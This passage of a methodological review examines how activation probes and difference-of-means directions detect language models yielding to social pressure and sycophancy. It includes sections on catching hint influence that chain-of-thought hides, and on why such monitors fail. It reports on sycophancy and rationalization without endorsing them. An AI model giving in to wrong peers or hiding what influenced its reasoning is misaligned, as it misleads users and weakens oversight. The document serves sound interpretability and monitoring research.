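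When Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the ending but kept the stored averages, the share was between 43.5 and 48.5 per cent for all 16 versions. This was because the averages didn't fit activations from the new position, not because the peers had stopped affecting the model. After they recomputed the averages there, the share in a test with four peers ranged from 8 per cent when none was wrong to 68 per cent when all were.

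Computing the stored averages from 2,000 questions instead of 400 lowered the share with four wrong peers from 68 to 49 per cent and raised the share with no wrong peers from 8 to 39 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the wider range of subjects in the larger set. More training data may therefore make the stored averages worse if the new data differ from the trials being scored.

Changing the prompt template can change both the model's behaviour and the score. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three wrong peers on 8 per cent of questions when its own earlier answer was visible, and on 89 per cent when the prompt replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". The study also scored how strongly the activations represented an unstated fact behind the model's original answer. On questions where the model gave in under both prompts, hiding the earlier answer lowered this score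 by 0.44 in Qwen3.5-4B but raised it by 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Using a direction with the wrong model may not cause an error message. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096 numbers per activation, so a vector from one can be used to score activations from the other, even though their entries have no shared meaning. Even two versions of one model can give different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three difference-of-means directions for giving in to an objection. The first uses replies from two checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), and the others use only one. The most effective direction for steering used a single checkpoint and replies with an added phrase such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake".

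A stored direction needs a definition of its label as well as a name. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, "altruistic" means that GPT-4.1-mini rated a response at 50 or above on a scale from 0 to 100. The direction also comes from activations averaged over the whole response, so its scores may not carry over to the last token of a prompt. Saving a few complete prompts with their expected scores is a simple safeguard against all of these mistakes, because a later user can rerun them before scoring anything new.

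### Ways to score a trial

Let *h* be the new activation and *v* the stored direction, scaled to length one. Let *m* be a reference activation, such as the average without a cue, and let a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> be the average projections of the two training classes. The usual scores are:

> projection = h · v
>
> centred projection = (h − m) · v
>
> cosine = (h · v) / ‖h‖
>
> scaled score = (h · v − a<sub>0</sub>) / (a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>)

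Centring subtracts the same number from every projection, so it makes scores easier to read without changing their order or the AUROC. Subtracting the projection for the same question asked alone instead removes each question's own baseline, so the amount subtracted varies between questions. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) applies this idea to outputs rather than activations. It measures how much the model favours the option that agrees with the user over the alternative, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, and takes the difference.

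The scaled score puts the average training trial without a cue at 0 and the average one with a cue at 1. New trials can fall outside that range. For a difference of means, a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub> is the vector's original length. For the cue direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the earlier example, the training averages are 0.3 and 5.3, and four activations score as follows:

| Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine | Scaled score |
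|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 2.24 | 2.0 | 0.894 | 0.34 |
| (4, 0, 2) | 4.47 | 4.0 | 0.894 | 0.74 |
| (3, 0.5, 4) | 5.02 | 5.0 | 0.995 | 0.94 |
| (3, 4, 4) | 6.40 | 5.0 | 0.781 | 0.94 |

The first two activations point the same way, but one is twice as long, so its projection is twice as large while the cosine is the same. The last two are from the earlier trials in which the peers named King's College. The model kept its answer in one trial and gave in to the peers in the other. The projections are equal, but the cosine is lower for the trial where the model gave in, because the activation is also larger along the yielding direction. A researcher who used only the cosine might conclude that the cue was weaker in that trial.

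Cosine similarity is useful when the length of the activation vector should not affect the score. In an unreviewed forum post, the author froze a direction for "pro-human values" in OLMo-3-32B and used it to score texts submitted by the public. The program puts each text in front of 16 fixed neutral prompts and averages the change in cosine with the direction at the last token. The author chose cosine so that nobody could raise a score just by making the activation vectors longer.

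Raw projections are not comparable between layers or models because the activations differ in scale. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so vectors tend to grow with depth. Based on the average variances given earlier, a typical entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and more than 60 in Gemma-3-12B, so a shift that would be negligible in Gemma, such as 5, would be huge in Llama.

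Scaling removes the units, but the meaning of a score of 1 still depends on the training cue. It represents more pressure if the training prompts had ten peers than if they had one. Scaling also hides any overlap between the classes, because it always puts their averages at 0 and 1. The stored standard deviations show how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. In Tam's study of political tweets, for example, the two parties' averages on a logistic direction at layer 18 were 1.94 standard deviations apart. That direction had an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference of means at the same layer, so the record should also name the fitting method.

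A researcher can compare models by fitting a direction in each one and checking how similarly the directions rank the same trials. The forum post reports rank correlations of about 0.45 to 0.61 for 80 texts in OLMo and two Llama models.

A stored direction can also score prompts unlike the ones it was trained on. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that asked for statements by 552 American politicians, labeled with an established measure of each politician's ideology. Without refitting, the same probes predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models imitated those outlets. For a consensus direction, one could similarly train on prompts with scripted peers and then score prompts that cite an opinion poll.

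### A table of trials

The six trials below are invented. The model answers every question correctly without peers, and in each trial the peers all give the same wrong answer. Baseline confidence is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with no peers. The scaled scores use the training averages of 0.3 and 5.3.

| Trial | Peers | Baseline confidence | Projection | Scaled score | Conformed |
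|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.06 | – |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.40 | No |
| C | 3 | 0.90 | 4.3 | 0.80 | No |
| D | 3 | 0.55 | 4.8 | 0.90 | Yes |
| E | 5 | 0.95 | 5.3 | 1.00 | No |
| F | 5 | 0.60 | 5.8 | 1.10 | Yes |

A researcher could test whether the score rises with the number of peers, whether it differs between trials where the model conforms and trials where it doesn't, and whether it predicts conformity among answers the model gives with equal confidence. No published study appears to have answered all three questions by scoring individual trials on a consensus direction, but several have done something similar for one of them.

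#### Does the score rise with the number of peers?

In the table, the average scaled score rises with the number of peers, from 0.06 with none to 0.40 with one, 0.85 with three and 1.05 with five. However, the prompt also gets longer and repeats the wrong answer more often as peers are added.

A better test keeps the number of peers fixed and varies how many are wrong. Kumarappan and Mujoo did this with four peers, although they scored trials using the stored averages for the answer letters rather than a consensus direction. With the averages recomputed for the shorter prompts, the share of yielding trials was 8, 20, 24, 36 and 68 per cent for zero to four wrong peers. In the original prompts, the share stayed below 13 per cent until all four peers were wrong, then rose to 80 per cent, a jump that a straight-line fit would miss.

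A score that rises with group size may not match the model's behaviour. In *Silent Dissent*, Gemma-4-E4B-it gave in to three wrong peers on 25 per cent of questions but to five on only 8 per cent. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also found that a single model's shift did not always grow between five and ten participants. In such cases, a cue direction might correctly produce a higher score for the larger group even though that group has less effect on the answer.

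#### Does the score differ between trials that conform and trials that don't?

Among the five trials with peers, the average score is 1.00 when the model conformed and 0.73 when it didn't. The conforming trial scores higher in five of the six pairings of a conforming trial with a non-conforming one, an AUROC of 0.83. But the model didn't conform in the only trial with a single peer, and that trial's score lowers the non-conforming average. Between trials with the same number of peers, the gap is only 0.10.

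Kumarappan and Mujoo's yielding detector may have a similar problem. It is a logistic probe that predicts from an earlier layer whether the model will yield. Its AUROC on trials with named peers was 0.69 at layer 10 and 0.82 at layer 13. The AUROC at layer 13 rose to 0.925 when they combined these trials with trials in three other formats, such as peers' answers presented as the model's own earlier messages or as tool output.

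The researchers conclude that a detector needs training on several formats. Part of the increase could instead come from recognising the format, since the yielding rates in the four formats were 76, 81, 98 and 98 per cent. Ranking trials by their format's rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75. Each question also appeared in all four formats, and the researchers don't mention keeping its versions together in cross-validation. Their main measure of yielding is based on the activation at layer 25, so the detector may be predicting a later activation rather than the model's answer.

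*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* avoids the problem of shared questions by scoring each objection trial on a yielding direction fitted without any trial from the same question. At the best layer, the AUROC was only 0.58 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. Only one of the study's four kinds of objection mentioned other people, and both models were much smaller than Kumarappan and Mujoo's, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

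*Silent Dissent* compares models that gave in with models that held their answer, using a different kind of score. For instance, the peers might name the wrong country for a person's birth. The researchers then looked for a particular city in that country which nobody had mentioned. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates an activation into the words the model is disposed to produce. The score is how often the city ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the rate for an unrelated city. The averages for these unmentioned links were:

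| Model | Gave in | Held its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The prompts in both groups contained the same kind of wrong answer from three peers, so exposure to that text can't explain the gap. But the groups consist of different questions, and the models may have been less confident on those where they adopted the peers' answer.

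#### Does the score add anything to baseline confidence?

In the invented table, the two trials that conformed have the lowest baseline confidence, 0.55 and 0.60. Confidence alone therefore separates the outcomes perfectly, and the score may only reflect the model's uncertainty. With several hundred trials, a researcher could test this by fitting a logistic regression to those with peers:

> log(P / (1 − P)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × score + β<sub>2</sub> × confidence + γ<sub>n</sub>

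Here *P* is the probability that the model conforms. Confidence is best entered as the log odds of the baseline answer. The term γ<sub>n</sub> is a separate constant for each number of peers, with one group size as the reference, so the effect of group size can take any shape, including a jump at unanimity. The coefficient β<sub>1</sub> measures how strongly the score predicts conformity among trials with the same confidence and number of peers. If β<sub>1</sub> is 3, for example, an increase of 0.1 in the scaled score multiplies the odds of conforming by e<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.35.

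Trials of the same question are not independent, so the standard errors should be clustered by question. It also helps to fit the regression with and without the score and compare the AUROC on new questions. The direction also has to come from separate questions.

A positive β<sub>1</sub> could still reflect uncertainty if the confidence measure is poor. The activations may carry a more accurate signal of uncertainty than the probability of one answer, and the score would then predict conformity because it reflects uncertainty. Asking the question on its own many times and recording how often the answer changes would give a second measure of confidence to include.

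No published study appears to have fitted this regression for a consensus direction. Kumarappan and Mujoo come closest to holding confidence fixed, because they kept only questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8. This narrows the range of confidence but doesn't remove its effect within that range. Bito et al. and Zhang & Chen compare whole conditions rather than relating each trial's score to its answer.

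A yes-or-no outcome also discards information, because a model can move most of the way towards the group's answer without switching. Replacing logistic regression with linear regression would let the probe instead predict the change in preference that *THESIS-MoE* measures. *Sycophantic Anchors* used activations to predict a similar graded quantity, how strongly a reasoning model prefers the user's suggestion. Small neural networks explained 48 to 74 per cent of the variance, 1.7 to 4.1 times as much as linear regression. If consensus behaves similarly, even the best single direction will leave much of the change in preference unexplained.

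## Testing whether the direction is more than an artefact

All of these scores are meaningful only if the direction reflects something real in the model. A difference of means can separate the trials it was computed from even when their labels are meaningless, and the size of this effect is easy to calculate.

### Separation from noise alone

Suppose a researcher assigns 52 trials at random to two classes of 26, and each of the 1,536 entries in an activation varies independently with a variance of 1. In each entry, the difference between the class averages has a variance of 1/26 + 1/26, or 2/26. Over all the entries, the difference has a typical length of:

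> √(1,536 × 2/26) ≈ 10.9

The two training classes lie about 11 standard deviations apart along this direction. The AUROC is 1.00 on the training trials and 0.5 on new ones.

Real activations produce a milder version of this because they vary mostly along a few directions. If λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on are the variances along the principal components, the number that replaces 1,536 in the formula is roughly:

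> D = (λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + …)² / (λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

If all the variances are equal, D is the number of entries. If a few dominate, it is much smaller. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, for example, one component held 46.6 per cent of the variance in Gemma-3-12B, so D was at most 1/0.466², or 4.6. With 26 trials per class, noise alone would give:

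| D | Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC on the training trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 10.9 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| 17 | 1.1 | 0.79 |
| 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

A low D doesn't protect a logistic probe in the same way, because it can put large weights on directions with little variance.

### Two small models under pushback

The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, published in September 2026. Its questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B each answered a question, received one of four scripted objections, and answered again. Qwen's first answer was right on 159 questions and Llama's on 164, and each of these questions appeared with all four objections. The models replaced a right answer with a wrong one at these rates:

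| Objection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: "Are you sure?" | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Social: "Everyone I've asked says that's wrong" | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Authoritative: the user claims to be an expert | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| Emotional: the answer upsets the user | 37.7% | 52.4% |
| All four | 41.8% | 43.1% |

No objection named an alternative answer, so these are harmful revision rates rather than conformity rates. Simple doubt caused the most revisions in Qwen and the emotional appeal caused the most in Llama, with the appeal to other people second in both. This difference between the models depended partly on wording. In a follow-up with five wordings of each objection, Aamir found no difference between simple doubt and the emotional appeal in Llama-3.2-1B. The emotional appeal alone caused a switch on 30 questions, and simple doubt alone did so on 35.

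The same objections corrected only 12.5 per cent of Qwen's initially wrong answers and 14.0 per cent of Llama's. Model size seems to matter, since in the follow-up the harmful rate in the Qwen family was 5.0 times the correction rate at 0.5 billion parameters but only 0.7 times at 14 billion. Size may help explain why Qu and colleagues' small models were easier to mislead than to correct, while Hussain and Nielbo's larger ones were not.

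These rates depend heavily on the grading method. With the text search mentioned earlier, they would have been about 18 points lower for Qwen and 24 for Llama. In an early run with the language model judge, the researchers' program counted every "INCORRECT" verdict as correct, because it searched for "CORRECT" first and "INCORRECT" contains that word. They noticed the error because the result implied that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered every trivia question correctly.

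### The validation protocol

The researchers fitted the yielding direction as a matched difference of means at the last token before the second answer. In a pilot with 26 yielding and 26 non-yielding trials from 13 questions, Qwen's direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on its training trials, and every layer scored between 0.7 and 0.8. On questions left out of the fit, the AUROC was 0.53.

The training AUROC at the layer later selected fell from 0.79 with 26 trials per class to 0.62 with the final 143 yielding and 212 non-yielding trials. Noise would produce almost exactly this fall. The first score corresponds to a D of about 17, and the same D gives 0.62 for the final set of trials. The agreement is partly luck, since trials of the same question are not independent.

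The full protocol has four parts. The researchers score each question's trials on a direction fitted without that question.

The protocol also repeats the procedure with labels shuffled within each question, to measure the AUROC it produces by chance. If a model yielded in three of a question's four trials, the shuffle assigns the "yielded" label to three of the four at random. This preserves how often the model yields on each question and removes only the link between the label and the individual trial.

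A positive control then applies the same procedure to a direction that should certainly exist, between prompts with and without an objection. Finally, the researchers set a pass mark in advance. The held-out AUROC had to reach 0.70 and also exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations. At full sample size, the results were:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on training trials | 0.623 | 0.708 |
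| Best AUROC on held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled labels, mean ± standard deviation | 0.504 ± 0.035 | 0.487 ± 0.047 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control on held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In both models, probes could perfectly decode whether an objection was present, but could barely decode, if at all, whether the model would give in to it. The same gap is likely for social consensus, so a high score for a direction that tracks the consensus cue is no evidence that there is a direction for yielding to it.

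Qwen's result exceeds its shuffled threshold by only 0.008, which is too little to count as even a weak success. The threshold depends on a standard deviation estimated from only 20 shuffles, which is uncertain by about 16 per cent. If the standard deviation were that much larger, the threshold would be 0.585 and Qwen's 0.582 would fall below it. The shuffled average is also close to 0.5, which suggests that it comes from a single layer, whereas Qwen's result is the best of 28 layers.

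Choosing the best of many positions can inflate a score much more than this. Aamir scanned all 784 attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B for a yielding direction. When the labels were shuffled, the best head reached an AUROC of 0.82 or more in about 5 per cent of shuffles. A fair test therefore compares the real heads' scores with the best score from each shuffle, and by that standard 12 heads carried a signal.

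Shuffling the labels doesn't detect confounds, because it breaks the link between the label and everything else in the prompt. One confound in this study is the type of objection. Ranking the trials by how often their type of objection succeeded gives an AUROC of 0.56 for Qwen and 0.57 for Llama, about the same as the probes. The probes' weak signal may therefore have come from the wording of the objection.

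### What the failure leaves open

The small sample is probably not the main reason for the failure. If D was about 17, a direction with a true AUROC of 0.75 would still have scored about 0.73 with this many trials.

Errors in the labels are a more serious concern. Aamir reports that one of the researchers regraded 200 responses from the same two small models and agreed with the judge on 81 per cent of them. The two disagreed on 20 of the 153 responses that both graded as simply right or wrong. If the researcher was right each time and the judge's errors were unrelated to the activations, those errors would lower a true AUROC of 0.75 to 0.68, just below the pass mark.

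The scoring may also hide a real direction, because it pools trials from different questions. Suppose the non-yielding trial scores 1.0 and the yielding trial 1.2 on one question, and they score 3.0 and 3.2 on another. The direction ranks the trials correctly within each question, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the first question's yielding trial scores lower than the second's non-yielding trial. Averaging the AUROCs calculated within each question would avoid this.

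The positive control is also very easy. The two sets of prompts differ in length and wording, so a perfect score shows that the code works but not that the method can detect a weak signal. A stricter control would be to add known vectors of different sizes to the activations of the trials with one of the shuffled labels, and find the smallest one the procedure detects.

The result also applies only to a difference of means at one token position. Correcting for covariance greatly improved the probes for truthfulness and sentiment described earlier, so a logistic probe might have done better here. The study included no causal test because its plan required a direction to pass first. The failure is only indirect evidence about consensus.

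### Larger models

The follow-up, which found usable directions only at 7 billion parameters and above, used the same protocol with 568 questions. The best held-out AUROCs were:

| Parameters (billions) | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.678 | – |
| 1 or 1.5 | 0.632 | 0.569 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.655 |
| 7 or 8 | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| 14 | 0.720 | – |

The smallest model's score is unreliable, because only 17 questions produced both outcomes and its shuffled threshold was 0.686. The Llama scores don't show an independent effect of size, since Meta derived the two smaller models from the 8-billion-parameter one.

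Even the best score may still partly reflect the type of objection. Each question appeared only once with each type, so a yielding and a non-yielding trial of the same question always had different types. On 64 questions, Qwen2.5-7B switched after either the simple or the emotional objection but not both, and in 49 of these cases it switched after the simple one. A probe that only detected the simple objection would therefore pick out the yielding trial in 77 per cent of these pairs. The AUROC of 0.778 covers all four types, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 77 per cent shows how large the effect could be.

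Aamir acknowledges this confound and found signs of it in the first layer's attention heads. These heads have barely begun to process the prompt, yet 57 per cent of them in Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their own shuffled thresholds, compared with 25 per cent in the middle layers. Aamir also computed a separate yielding direction within each type of objection. All 46 cosine similarities between these directions were positive, which suggests that the main direction isn't only a detector of objection types.

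Such similarities are not informative on their own. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) compared two difference-of-means directions, one for giving up right answers and one for correcting wrong answers. Their cosine similarity was 0.785, but shuffling the labels gave similarities of 0.6 to 0.9, so Lee withdrew the measurement. When activations vary mostly along a few directions, the noise in any two differences of means tends to lie along those directions. A cleaner design for the follow-up's question would repeat each question with several wordings of the same objection, so that both outcomes could occur within one type.

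Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found stronger signals in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt suggested a wrong option with a sentence such as "I think the answer is X". They computed a difference of means between trials where the model switched to that option and trials where it kept the correct one. They tested it by holding out one whole dataset at a time, and the AUROC ranged from 0.76 in Mistral-7B to 0.88 in OLMo-2-7B.

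The answer format, as well as model size, may explain the higher scores. These models had to answer with a single letter immediately after the last token of the prompt, so the activation at that token had to contain most of the decision. In the capitulation studies, the model wrote a free-form reply, so the outcome could still change as it wrote.

The random directions that Gupta and colleagues used for comparison had an AUROC of about 0.50. Any direction related to the difficulty of the question would beat that, so the comparison rules out very little. They ran a better control on the five base models, the versions before instruction tuning, four of which almost never followed the cues. They gave these models the same prompts and used their activations to predict which questions the tuned versions would switch answers on. For the suggested answer, the average AUROC was 0.70 with the suggestion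 in the prompt and 0.54 without it, so question content alone explained little of the signal. But this also shows that a probe can predict when a tuned model will yield from the activations of a base model that hardly ever does. Part of what the probe detects is probably how the suggestion relates to the question, rather than a decision to give in.

A model's confidence is a harder baseline to beat. Lee tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, objecting with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The probability a model gave its first answer predicted whether it would abandon a correct one with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. Confidence alone could therefore clear a pass mark of 0.70 if the researcher didn't compare trials of the same question. Adding a logistic probe to confidence gave:

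| Model and reply limit | Confidence | Confidence and probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 0.747 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 0.797 | 0.841 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 256 tokens | 0.754 | 0.806 |

In a fourth, smaller run, with only 58 abandoned answers, the probe added nothing. The probe alone never did significantly better than confidence. Lee recorded these activations before the model's first answer, when the prompt contained no objection yet, so whatever the probe added can't be a representation of social pressure. It must reflect something about the question or the model's uncertainty that the probability doesn't capture.

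A yielding direction may also represent a general tendency to change answers. To test this, Lee trained probes on whether a model corrected its wrong answers and used them to predict whether it would abandon right ones. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC across layers was 0.59 to 0.67 when replies were limited to 96 tokens and 0.41 to 0.49 when the limit was 1,024. The activations just after the objection are the same under both limits, so only the outcomes differed. The definition of the label should therefore include the limit on reply length.

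### Hints and reasoning traces

Probes can also predict whether a hint will change the answer of a model that reasons before answering. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. For different hints, they attributed that option to an expert, put it in the model's own earlier response, or placed it in a metadata tag. The researchers drew the training and test questions from separate pools, so no question appeared in both sets with different hints.

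Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 whether it would switch to the hinted option. After the reasoning, they were better than GPT-5-nano, which read the full text, at telling whether a model that had chosen the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint. The researchers excluded cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint. However, the main probes were non-linear and linear ones were mostly weaker, so these figures overstate what a single direction could do.

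The cue was again much easier to decode than its effect. At the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, a probe identified with 99 per cent accuracy which of four options the expert had named. Accuracy fell almost to chance (25 per cent) in the middle of the reasoning, then rose to 95 per cent near the end. A researcher who looked for a consensus cue only in the middle might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

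*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* reports higher scores, with linear probes reaching AUROCs of up to 0.95 in OLMo-3.1-32B and 0.87 in OLMo-3-7B. The write-up is unreviewed, and its author calls it "extremely rushed". The author used 80 per cent of the questions for training and the rest for testing, so all versions of a question were in the same set.

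The probe can still use the type of hint under that split. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter model followed 11 per cent of hints that only reordered the options and 82 per cent of those that claimed unauthorised access to the answer key. Ranking the 264 test trials only by how often the model followed each of the six types of hint gives an AUROC of 0.75. When the author trained and tested on one type at a time, the average AUROC after reasoning was 0.845, against 0.945 for all types together. The author also chose the best layer using the test questions.

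The best AUROC at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, was 0.849. The author suggested that this may partly reflect question difficulty and proposed the right control, a probe trained on the same questions without hints, but had not yet run it. A layer 36 probe trained at the end of the prompt scored only 0.563 when tested at the end of the reasoning. If this model has a yielding direction, it changes between the two positions.

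### Comparing the probe with the text

A probe can score well on new questions by detecting words that occur more often in one class. Researchers test for this by training a classifier on the text alone. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted to give rare words more influence.

This baseline is more useful for some directions than others. For a cue direction, word counts will usually separate the classes perfectly, which no probe can beat, so a better test is whether the direction works on a cue with different words. For a match direction with the four balanced cells described earlier, word counts should do no better than guessing, because "Four other people all chose King's College over Peterhouse" contains the same words as the version with the names swapped. If a text classifier succeeds here, the prompts are unbalanced. For a yielding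 direction, the baseline is essential, because the topic of the question and the wording of the cue may both predict the outcome.

The text classifier needs to be trained and tested on the same questions as the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows this rule in a study of whether models represent who wrote a text. It holds out whole groups of related texts, shuffles labels within those groups, and compares the probe with four baselines. The baselines use short character sequences, short word sequences, surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the model's input vectors before the first layer. This average is especially useful for consensus because it has as many entries as the activation.

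The classifier should also see exactly the text that the model had processed when the researcher recorded the activation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cuts the text off at that point. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* records activations at the end of the model's reply, after the model has agreed or disagreed with the user. Its AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 therefore measure how well a probe recognises sycophancy in a finished reply, not how well it predicts sycophancy.

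Even a fair baseline can be too weak. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct. Predictions from the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for TF-IDF on the same text, but were no better than those of a fine-tuned language model given the same text. Since the model computes its activations from the text, no baseline can prove that they contain information missing from the text. A baseline can only show that the information isn't available from simple features.

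It also matters when the activations are recorded. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes for a model's decision whether to intervene were only modestly better than TF-IDF before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. A yielding probe that reads the last token of the prompt may therefore be only slightly better than a text baseline. *Why2Speak* also chose its layers using only the training data, which avoids the bias from picking the best layer on the test questions. Lee found that this bias raised scores by about 0.02.

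### New wordings and new datasets

Testing on held-out questions shows whether a direction works on more trials of the same kind, but not whether it works with other cues, because the same few templates appear in training and testing. Aamir used five wordings of each objection but held out questions rather than wordings. A stricter test of a consensus direction would hold out both questions and wordings at once.

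The results from related concepts suggest that scores will fall in such a test:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC on similar trials | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | Opinion sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion sycophancy | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| One type of hint, OLMo-3.1-32B | Another type of hint | 0.845 | 0.745 |
| Unsafe and safe prompts from XSTest, four model families | Prompts from OR-Bench | 0.88–0.93 | 0.67–0.84 |

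The last row comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which also trained text classifiers. The best of these had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, and a text classifier trained on XSTest scored 0.64 on the new dataset. In one of the four families, the probe's advantage over the text classifier shrank to about 0.03. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than its probe on new datasets.

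A probe's cut-off may transfer worse than its ranking. In the same study, a cut-off that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower overall. Similarly, a consensus probe could rank opinion polls correctly by how many people agree, but score them all below a cut-off chosen for scripted peers.

A probe may score lower after transfer because its direction depended on the old wording, or because the new cue affects the model less. Fitting a second probe on the new trials helps to distinguish these causes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on opinion sycophancy reached 0.92 on held-out opinion trials, where the factual probe had reached only 0.61. The activations therefore contained the information, but along a different direction from the factual probe's.

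## Whether consensus has a direction of its own

A direction can detect consensus in new questions, wordings and datasets without being specific to consensus. It may respond just as strongly to a single expert or an insistent user. Some researchers argue that it would, because models process all social pressure along one shared direction. Others report separate directions for kinds of influence that affect the model's answers in the same way.

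### One direction for all social pressure

Zhang and Chen make the boldest claim for a shared direction. They tested 15 models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions under two kinds of pressure. In one, an authoritative user insisted on a wrong answer, and in the other, three agents agreed on it. They call it sycophancy when a model gives in to the user and conformity when it gives in to the agents. The two rates were correlated across models (R² = 0.31, p = 0.03).

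They describe this as a strong relationship, but an R² of 0.31 leaves 69 per cent of the variation in conformity unexplained. The corresponding correlation is 0.56, and with only 15 models its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.83. The correlation could also have a simpler cause than a shared mechanism. A model that changes its answers whenever someone asks again would have a high rate under both kinds of pressure.

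Zhang and Chen recorded activations in Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and InternLM3-8B at the last token before the answer, using neutral prompts and prompts with mild or aggressive pressure toward sycophancy or conformity. They plotted the first two principal components for each model. In each plot, the sycophancy and conformity averages moved away from the neutral average at an acute angle to each other. They infer that the two directions have high cosine similarity and that both pressures activate a shared "compliance subspace".

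However, they give no cosine, and an acute angle only means that the cosine is above 0. In InternLM3-8B, the user moved the activations mainly along the first component and the agents moved them mainly along the second, which suggests that the angle is not far from 90 degrees.

A two-dimensional plot can also make two shifts look more alike than they are. Suppose the shifts appear in the plot as (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If each shift also has a part of length 5 in the components outside the plot, and those two parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the full shifts is 8/35, or about 0.23.

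Even a high cosine would be hard to interpret, because the user's authority and the agents' agreement both add text and a wrong answer to the same neutral prompt. Suppose the added text and wrong answer move the activation by a vector **c**, the user's authority adds **a**, and the agents' agreement adds **b**. If the three vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between **c** + **a** and **c** + **b** is 0.5, so the plot would show an angle of 60 degrees even though authority and agreement had nothing in common. The speaker-free prompts described earlier could be used to measure **c**, but this experiment did not include any.

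*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) computed the average change in activation caused by each of several personas, including a physician. One principal component accounted for 91.0 per cent of the variance among these vectors in a Gemma model and 81.9 per cent in a Qwen model. The vectors were nearly orthogonal to a direction for factual knowledge, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 at the peak layer. This is good evidence that different authorities share a direction, but all the personas were individuals, so the result may not extend to groups.

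### The scores S and I

Zhang and Chen also propose a rule for when a model gives in. It uses logits, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If L is the logit of an answer, their "social emotional signal" S and "information calibration signal" I are:

> S = L(wrong | pressure) − L(wrong | neutral)
>
> I = L(right | neutral) − L(wrong | neutral)

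S measures how much the pressure raises the wrong answer, and I measures how strongly the model preferred the right answer beforehand. The rule is that the model complies when S is greater than I. But the neutral logit of the wrong answer appears in both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

> S − I = L(wrong | pressure) − L(right | neutral)

If the model simply chooses the higher of the two logits, it complies when L(wrong | pressure) is greater than L(right | pressure). The rule makes almost the same comparison, except that it uses the right answer's logit from the neutral prompt. It therefore already contains half of the outcome it is supposed to predict. It can fail only when the pressure also changes the right answer's logit, as in this invented example:

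| Prompt | Logit of Peterhouse (right) | Logit of King's College (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 8 |
| Pressure | 11 | 11.5 |

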